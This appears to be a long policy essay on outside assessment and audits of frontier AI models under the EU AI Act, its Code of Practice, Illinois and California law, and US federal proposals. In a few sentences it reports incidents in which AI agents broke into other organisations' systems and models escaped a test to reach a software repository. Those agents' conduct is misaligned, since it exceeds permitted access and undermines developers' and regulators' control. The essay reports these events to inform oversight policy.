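Counting users doesn't work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't track the copies. Training compute is a better measure because it is fixed before publication. Smith and colleagues note that the EU's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. Illinois's definitions contain no open-source exemption, and they count letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. Under the revenue test, however, a laboratory with $50 million in revenue could publish a model trained with more than 10^26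 operations without an audit, even though it could never recall the model. Others could then remove the model's refusal behavior with very little compute.

A model used only inside the company that developed it has no outside users and brings in no revenue directly. The EU's duties apply mainly to those who make a model available in the EU, so they don't suit internal models well. Illinois handles these models better because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold, whether or not it releases the model. Illinois also requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover risks from internal use.

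### What Illinois catches through the developer

The audit duty in Illinois falls on the company. Suppose the company in the distillation example has revenue of $2 billion. It keeps its large model for internal use and sells the small one, along with a middle-sized model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Only the internal model is a frontier model, but training it makes the company a large frontier developer, which must hire an auditor every year. If Nesov is right about Anthropic's largest models, Anthropic is in much the same position.

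The auditor's report has to cover the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out. If one safety team handles all three models, customers of the two smaller ones get some benefit. But the safety framework only has to apply to frontier models, so the company could test its internal model thoroughly, sell the other two with hardly any testing and still receive a clean audit report. The company is "encouraged, but not required" to report serious incidents that involve the smaller models.

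A company that trains every model with fewer than 10^26 operations has none of these obligations, however capable its models are. Regulating the developer therefore works well for companies that train at least one very large model, but it doesn't cover a company that reaches the same capabilities with less compute.

### Should ordinary foundation models be assessed too?

The best argument for a single tier is that models far below any compute threshold can still cause harm. For example, a city's clinics and pharmacies might use chat tools built on the same small, cheap model, which gives wrong doses of children's medicine when parents ask in Somali. A Somali-speaking nurse from outside the company might have found the fault in an afternoon. The adopted EU definition of systemic risk would not cover this case, because it includes only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. *Regulating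 Foundation Models in the AI Act* asks whether this definition would leave out known risks of smaller models even when they become systemic.

Supporters of a single tier can also point to catastrophic risk. The California Legislature conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose such risk in future. Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap between cheap and dangerous models is shrinking. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Elsewhere the announcement refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so it is unclear whether the testing would apply to all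 companies.

The strongest argument for two tiers is that dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the most advanced models. If outsiders study those few models carefully and find that they cannot help a novice attack a hospital, testing weaker models for the same capability adds little. A single tier would also cover a very large number of models. Smith and colleagues cite the AI Act's guidance that a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training such a model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for the upper tier. Many university groups could do this, but most of them could not afford an audit.

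Even a much higher threshold may cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objects to a draft federal bill whose threshold of 10^25 he expects to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is a good argument against a fixed threshold but a weaker one against wide coverage, because a revenue test could exempt start-ups or the regulator could raise the threshold.

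The argument from early warning also has a gap. An assessor may find a frontier model acceptable because it refuses dangerous requests and its developer monitors for misuse. A cheaper model with the same abilities might appear a year later without either safeguard, and the earlier assessment would give no reason to think the cheaper model is safe.

The Somali example supports a modest outside check of widely used models by people who know the setting, which is much less than a full assessment of every foundation model. For catastrophic risk, two tiers make better use of a small number of assessors, provided that the upper tier contains the most capable models. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations alone no longer ensures that. The EU's combination of a lower threshold and a power to designate models is better suited to the problem, but it depends on the Commission noticing a capable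 model trained with little compute in time. The Commission can look for such models in the technical documentation, including test results, that most general-purpose models need.

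## What the law requires outside the United States

EU law does not require developers of general-purpose AI models to hire outside assessors. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess them, but their own staff may do the work. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice are expected to use outside evaluators in most cases. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

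### The duties in Article 55

*Article 55* of the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four duties:

- Evaluate the model with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it.
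- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties specifies who must do the testing. The only indication is in the preamble. Under *Recital 114*, developers should evaluate a model before it first goes on the market, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The presidency's early November 2023 wording, "internal or qualified external red teams", was similar and also allowed either kind. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. An annex also calls for developers to describe any internal or external adversarial testing in their technical documentation, as the presidency's late November text did.

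Risk assessment ranks as "must be done" on the scale of compulsion, but outside assessment is voluntary. The company in the earlier example could run the experiment with the novices itself, write up the results and comply without giving any outsider access to the model. The binding text dropped Parliament's independent experts, the Spanish register of testers and Stanford CRFM's approved auditors, and kept only the regulator's right to send in its own experts.

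### Outside testing in the drafts of the Code

The Act left the practical detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office with input from developers, researchers and civil-society groups. Their first draft, in November 2024, was much more demanding than the Act. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a measure that would require signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk. The AI Office or third parties could do the testing and might also review some of the developer's own evidence.

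The Decoder noted that the Act does not provide for such external audits. This was awkward for the drafters, because their code was supposed to help developers comply with the Act but was now asking for something the Act had left optional. The best defence is that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, which may include outside testing. The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), gives this reading some support in its opening principles, where signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

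By March 2025 the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had two commitments for all developers of general-purpose models and another 16 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Soder and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank interface, that mandatory outside assessment before release had become arguably the most contentious measure. Industry representatives were increasingly opposed. Soder and Oueslati rejected the concern that the measure would stifle innovation, but they accepted that the technology was sensitive and that the field of assessing it was still new.

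Their first argument was that developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as proof that profit corrupts internal checks. Boeing is a fair example, but Enron and Wirecard are poor ones because outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, signed off on the companies' accounts for years.

Soder and Oueslati also asked how the EU could exempt these models when it requires third-party assessment of syringes and boilers. They noted that EU legislators did not wait for the assessment industry to mature before passing the Digital Services Act, which requires yearly outside audits of very large online platforms. The comparison with platforms is good, but the claim that the EU requires external assessment in "all safety-critical industries" is too strong. Manufacturers may certify many kinds of machinery themselves, and under the AI Act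 most makers of high-risk systems check their own products.

On innovation, they argued that Europe will gain more from building products on foundation models than from training the largest ones. Unlike a carmaker, which can demand certificates from its suppliers, a start-up has to accept a large AI company's terms or go without the model. An independent assessment would give the start-up reliable information at little cost to the developer. Smaller model developers would also benefit, because they can't employ specialists in every risk and a larger market for assessment would lower prices. This argument is the strongest in the statement, but it depends on customers seeing the results. Under the final Code, developers send their full reports to the AI Office, and customers get a summary at most.

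Soder and Oueslati wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only for a developer that had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors and wanted governments to help pay for a market in assessment. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, has a similar search exemption. It adds an exemption they had not asked for, for models similar to earlier ones.

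The outside evaluators' task also shrank. In March, Soder and Oueslati described the measure as an independent review of the developer's risk management together with a series of tests. The final Code expects outsiders to do only the tests and leaves the rest of the risk assessment to the developer. For example, outsiders can show that novices find 18 flaws with the model's help, but the developer still decides how many would be too many.

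### The final rule, step by step

The rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter. Before releasing a model, a signatory applies it separately to each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

1. The developer runs its own evaluations. Outside ones come on top of these and do not replace them.
2. It compares the model with an earlier one that counts as a safe reference. If the new model is "similarly safe" or safer for the risk in question, the developer may skip outside evaluators for that risk.
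3. Otherwise it looks for qualified independent evaluators, and it has to start early. The Code's example of a proper effort is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.
4. It gives the evaluators it appoints adequate access, information and time.
5. If it cannot appoint anyone suitable, it may go ahead without them. It must then count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
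6. In its report on the model to the AI Office, it includes any available reports from the evaluators or justifies the exemption it used.

This is a "do it or explain why not" rule, and the public call makes the second exemption harder to abuse. A developer that sent a few emails and got no reply could hardly claim to have matched a month-long open call. A developer could still deter evaluators by offering a short testing period or poor access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, complain that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The AI Office has since held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the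 workshop report.

The duty to allow for uncertainty could decide whether a model passes, but the Code doesn't say how large the allowance should be. Suppose the company in the earlier example finds no evaluator. In its own retest, novices find 9 flaws with the model's help and 5 without it. That is 1.8 times as many, just under the company's limit of 2. If the company adds a fifth to allow for testers who may not have tried very hard, the result is 2.16 and the model fails. If it adds only a tenth, the result is 1.98 and the model passes. The company chooses the allowance, so it decides how much the lack of an outside evaluator counts against the model.

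After release, the Code also calls for signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model to help with monitoring, again unless the model is similarly safe to a reference model. This comes closer to the scale and diversity that Bommasani and colleagues claim as advantages of third parties, since more than one team can examine the model and none has to finish before a launch date.

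### A new model that resembles an old one

According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the judgement that a model is similarly safe rests partly on comparable benchmark performance. The Code sets three conditions: the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and there must be no known difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could increase the risk.

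Imagine that a company releases a model called Alder after outside evaluators have tested it for help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. The company judges both risks acceptable and reports to the AI Office. Eight months later it trains Birch, which is cheaper to run, and gives both models two quick tests:

| Test | Alder | Birch | Outside evaluators for Birch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tasks solved, out of 200 | 124 | 121 | Not needed, if the other two conditions hold |
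| Biology questions answered correctly, out of 150 | 81 | 96 | Needed |

The company can release Birch without outside testing for cyberattacks, but it must look for evaluators with expertise in biological weapons. If it also lets Birch operate a computer unattended for days, which Alder could not do, the cyber exemption probably no longer applies either. Even with the same scores, a model that can keep trying for days may be more dangerous than one that answers a single question.

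This is a sensible way to save scarce evaluators for new dangers. But the company runs the comparison itself, so its own tests determine whether an outsider has to test anything. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models master them. If Alder and Birch both solved all 200 security tasks, the tie would not show which was better at attacking a hospital.

The reference model may not have had an outside evaluation either. It can be a model that went through the Code's full process after a failed search for evaluators, or one that reached the market before the Code existed. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Future of Life Institute describes the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe", which overstates the evidence required because the comparison may include no independent evidence.

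### What signing the Code does

The second paragraph of *Article 55* lets a developer rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and that enforcement starts a year later.

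Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the Act. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act or the Commission's formal demands, but not merely for breaking the Code. If a signatory released a model with no outside evaluation and qualified for neither exemption, the Commission would have to argue that the company's testing fell short of Article 55. The company's failure to do what it had promised would be useful evidence.

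A company that never signed has made no such promise and could argue, with support from Recital 114, that thorough internal testing is adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. The expectation of outside evaluation is therefore weakest for developers that refuse to accept it, which is a serious flaw if the purpose is to check companies that are not trusted to evaluate themselves.

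### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

A developer cannot opt out of an evaluation by the Commission. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model in two situations, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It may check whether the developer complies with the Act if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel. "In particular" suggests that the Office need not wait for an alert, so it could probably examine a major new model without evidence of a problem, though the Act does not oblige it to.

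Before it demands access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about internal testing and safeguards. A demand must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for refusal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for, among other things, the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the Commission's work. The regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

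If the Commission appoints independent experts, it can choose members of the scientific panel directly, recruit through an open call, or use the EU's procurement procedure. It may keep a standing list, similar to the Spanish presidency's register except that the regulator chooses the experts. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared owners, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them.

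The developer may object to an expert but cannot pick a replacement. In the earlier security consultancy example, the company wrote the test script, set the dates and received the results in confidence. Here the Commission would control all three, and the experts could test the model without the company watching. Judged by who controls the assessment, this is more independent than anything the Code provides.

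A bad result does not automatically keep a model off the market. The Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can stop a model from reaching the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage. This is well short of requiring a model to pass an assessment before release, because a model can go on sale without the Commission having looked at it.

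Lawyers disagree about how far the power applies before a model's release. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that there is no clear consensus about models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation based on concepts such as "placing on the market". This matters in practice because several of the incidents of summer 2026 involved models under test. If Gori's doubts are right, the Commission may be unable to examine a dangerous model until the developer decides to sell it.

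### Questions to developers, but no announced evaluation

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that uses them had 36 people. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, and that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

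Some of the questions concern outside assessment. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. She would not name the companies. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission has its first ground for an evaluation.

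In October, Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has also had trouble learning about incidents. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May incident in which models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software repository.

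In a November follow-up, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups urging the EU to move from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. They have a point, since the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92 by early December, and written questions mostly produce more of the developer's own account.

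The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change this power; the official consolidated text of Article 92 marks no amendment. The AI Office could already supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendments make it the sole authority for most of these systems, in place of national regulators, so one regulator can now trace a fault from a developer's model into the developer's own chatbot. But the amendments added no requirement to use outside assessors for general-purpose models, and the extra supervision may leave the AI Office's small staff less time for model evaluations.

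### The UK, China, South Korea and Vietnam

The UK, China, South Korea and Vietnam do not require developers to have general models assessed by an independent private body. The UK has no statute on this, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. China comes closest to requiring models to pass an outside assessment. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose public service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with state authorities, who test the model before the service opens. They check largely for prohibited content, and the rule does not cover models that a company uses only internally. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to assess and reduce the risks and report to the science ministry, but they may do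 the assessment themselves. The act defines "high-impact AI" as AI used in sensitive areas such as health care or hiring. Companies should seek outside certification for it but may sell it without. Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and requires outside certification for certain high-risk systems on a government list. This could apply to a medical product built on a foundation model, but the certificate would cover the product rather than the model.

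## What the law requires in the United States

American law does not require developers to have outsiders assess the risks of a foundation model. Illinois comes closest, requiring the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they comply with the state's AI safety law. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring audits earlier but left them out of the laws they enacted. Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had passed by early December 2026.

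### Audits that California and New York dropped

According to LegiPlex's digest of the bill, California's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to check their compliance with its safety provisions, and the state's attorney general could have read the full report on request. One provision would have banned the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. An auditor could hardly have checked compliance with that ban without judging how dangerous the models were, so this audit would have been closer to a risk assessment than the audit required by the law Illinois has since enacted.

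Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, raising at least two objections that were not about auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that he agreed the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he also objected that the bill set strict standards by model size without enough regard to whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

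The next attempt was SB 53. In July 2025 the bill's author agreed to annual audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, because the expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto recommended third-party assessment. The audits would not start until 2030, giving the young auditing industry time to grow. The audit requirement was removed by September. The committee's analysis that month, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended.

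Legislators also narrowed several other provisions that affect outside assessment:

| Subject | Earlier drafts of SB 53 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| What a developer discloses about outside assessors | Their access before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on their work or on what they could reveal | The extent of their involvement |
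| Contractors who want to warn the state | Some protection | None |
| Cyberattacks covered | Those a model carries out or assists | Those a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The weaker disclosure requirement may matter as much as the loss of the audit. Under the July draft, the company in the earlier security consultancy example would have had to publish the restrictions it placed on the testers. Under the final text, it could probably comply by saying only that an outside consultancy ran one of its tests, which would reassure readers more than it should.

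New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, does not require independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as having "no analog in California or New York law". The committee wrote in July 2025 that the RAISE Act, which both houses had recently passed, did require them. However, the committee's footnote links to "amendment A" of the bill, so the clause may have been removed before the final vote.

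California instead requires disclosure. A large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds "if any" when describing this second requirement, which would let a developer comply by stating that it used none. A developer may not make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it would risk breaking the law if it claimed an assessment that never took place. New York's law is very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper (2026).

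### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the act's audit requirement a "significant step further" than the other two states' laws. Much of the rest of the act follows California's wording closely, including the list of subjects that a safety framework must cover. This supports the view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) that California's choices have consequences elsewhere.

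The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Suppose a company trained its first frontier model in 2027 and its annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2028. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the company qualifies on 1 January 2029 and must start hiring auditors from 1 April.

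The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on safety frameworks, public reports on new models, summaries of the risks from internal use, and false statements. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior staff to carry them out and given them enough authority
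- the methods of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "substantially" or "material", so if a company promised twelve tests for each model and ran eleven, the auditor has to decide whether the missing test matters. This discretion is reasonable, because a trivial omission should not count as much as skipping the only test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. But two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company, and the company chooses which one to hire.

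The audit does not cover other parts of the Act, including the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours and the ban on retaliating against staff who report dangers. Both are outside section 10, so an auditor could find that a company fully complied with that section even if it had broken both rules. An auditor might still notice a missed incident report, because the safety framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

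The first round of audits may also be slow and limited. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor annually but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Developers must start following a framework on the same day the audit duty begins, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with Illinois law to examine. Frameworks that companies already publish under California's law would help, but Illinois gave auditors only about 18 months from the signing to prepare, while the California draft would have given them more than four years.

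### What the public and the state can read

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

Law firms have disagreed on whether the state also receives the unredacted report. The statute gives the state no right to it. Another clause lets the agency and the attorney general access the report on request, but "with redactions", which adds little because they already have the redacted copy. This clause may be a weakened version of a similar one in SB 1047, which would have given California's attorney general the full text.

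The confusion probably comes from another clause, which exempts from freedom of information requests any unredacted version of the report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. This would protect a full report that a developer volunteered or handed over in a lawsuit, for example, but it does not oblige the developer to provide one.

The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Suppose an auditor writes, "The company skipped its March test for help with biological weapons in order to meet a launch date." The company might have grounds to redact how the test works, but hardly the fact that it skipped the test. If it redacted the whole sentence anyway and cited public safety, the attorney general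 would have trouble finding out. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report.

The Act also neither requires nor expressly permits the auditor to warn the state about an urgent danger, and the developer may impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. The Act's ban on gagging contracts protects "covered employees", which seems to mean the developer's own staff.

### Penalties for skipping an audit

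A large frontier developer that fails to have the audit done risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue.

These are small sums for companies this large. If the attorney general treated each missed year as one violation, a developer that skipped three consecutive audits would pay at most $7 million. For a company with annual revenue of $2 billion, the maximum first penalty is $1 million, or 0.05% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $60 million. Large developers will probably comply anyway, since a refusal would be public and look terrible to customers, but a company that expects a damning report might prefer to pay the penalty.

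The Illinois audit ranks as "must be done" on the scale of compulsion, because the Act requires an audit but does not penalise an unfavourable report in itself. The attorney general can sue over conduct the report describes, such as a developer breaking a promise in its safety framework, but the Act gives nobody the power to stop a release because of an audit. The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

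From 2027, a large frontier developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file with the state before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a company could file it even if an audit had found serious problems.

### An audit of conduct or an assessment of risk?

Under Illinois's new third-party audit requirement, the auditor examines the developer's compliance and controls and may never test a model. DLA Piper's description of Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models" is therefore misleading. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) more accurately calls the requirement "independent verification".

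The difference matters because each developer writes its own safety framework. The Act lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but does not say where the thresholds should be. Suppose two companies test whether their models help untrained volunteers solve laboratory problems that a maker of biological weapons would face. Both then release their models without further safeguards:

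| | Strict company | Lenient company |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own limit on the model's help | 2 times the unaided score | 5 times the unaided score |
| Problems solved without the model, out of 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Problems solved with the model, out of 60 | 22 | 36 |
| Increase | 2.2 times | 3.6 times |
| Likely audit finding | Material deviation | Compliance |

The company with the lenient framework has the more dangerous model, but its audit report lists no violations, so anyone who used the audit findings to choose a supplier would choose the wrong one. The Act also gives companies a reason to write lenient or vague frameworks, because a company risks a penalty if it breaks its own framework, and such frameworks are harder to break. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, because experts can read them and see that a fivefold limit is lax.

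The Illinois Act requires a company's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If a company promises that outsiders will test every frontier model, the Act makes that promise binding and the auditor checks whether the company keeps it. The auditor has almost nothing to check if the framework says only that the company uses outsiders "where appropriate". The Act could therefore lead to a good deal of independent risk assessment, but only at companies that commit to it.

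The audit touches on the risk itself in one place. Section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with it has to consider whether the company's published claims are true. If the lenient company announced that its model gave volunteers "no meaningful help", an auditor who saw the score of 36 should object. A conscientious auditor might want to repeat the test. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that honestly ran a poor test would probably qualify for that exemption.

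The definition of catastrophic risk sets another limit. It covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The earlier hospital example, in which novices find software flaws with a model's help, would probably not count, however many patients died, because people would direct the attack. An early draft of SB 53 covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", but the final text did not, and Illinois adopted the narrower version.

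Illinois in effect requires an outside check on a company's own risk assessment. Developers have good reasons to neglect their promises in the weeks before a launch, and a yearly audit of their internal records makes that neglect harder to hide. But the audit may take place months after a model's release, and the auditor does not have to decide whether the model was safe enough to release.

### Voluntary access and federal pressure

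The federal government does not require audits. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" through which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The government itself would assess the models. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper a bad result would not block a model's release.

Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

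That seems fair, at least for the largest companies. A developer that has just watched a competitor lose two models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate. But under a good licensing system, companies also know what tests they have to pass. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. So outsiders cannot judge whether the government's tests are good or whether it treats all developers alike.

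### Bills in Congress

Three major proposals from members of Congress would give the government's role a legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three go further than Illinois in that a bad evaluation result could keep a model off the market.

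Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards. The regulator would have more freedom to respond to new dangers, but developers would find it harder to know in advance what a model had to pass. Companies might also challenge a decision to block a model as arbitrary, since there would be no published limit on, for example, how much a model could help with a cyberattack.

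Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a proposal to require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the EU for something similar in 2023, but wanted designated private bodies to do the checks. Prior approval could face the same delays as the EU's conformity assessment of high-risk systems.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could observe a model during development and internal use, which an annual auditor cannot do. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the evaluators might arrive after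 the first Illinois audits had begun.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would create a federal framework and suspend, for three years after enactment, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Newsweek's account mentions no outside assessor or power to block a release. If Congress enacted such a law in mid-2027 and courts decided that it covered the Illinois audit, the country's only audit mandate could be suspended before it produced a report, and there would be no compulsory audits in 2028 or 2029.

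Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with the Illinois Act to that extent. One condition is that the federal document requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The June executive order could not meet this condition because it requires no audits. Whether the SAFE AI draft could meet it is less clear, because a government employee stationed inside a company might know far more than an auditor but may not count as a "third party" under the Illinois Act.

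The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters would have to introduce them again.

### California's proposal for embedded evaluators

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large frontier developers. Under the earlier Californian bills and the Illinois law, developers hire their own auditors. AB 1 would also require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

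The developer would still do the main assessment, with a state-appointed outsider watching. In the example of the strict and lenient companies, an embedded evaluator could question the fivefold limit before the release, while the company could still change its plans. AB 1 would not make every release depend on the evaluator's approval. But after a bad finding, California's emergency services office could choose to issue an emergency order, which Newsweek reports could suspend a model's training, use or release.

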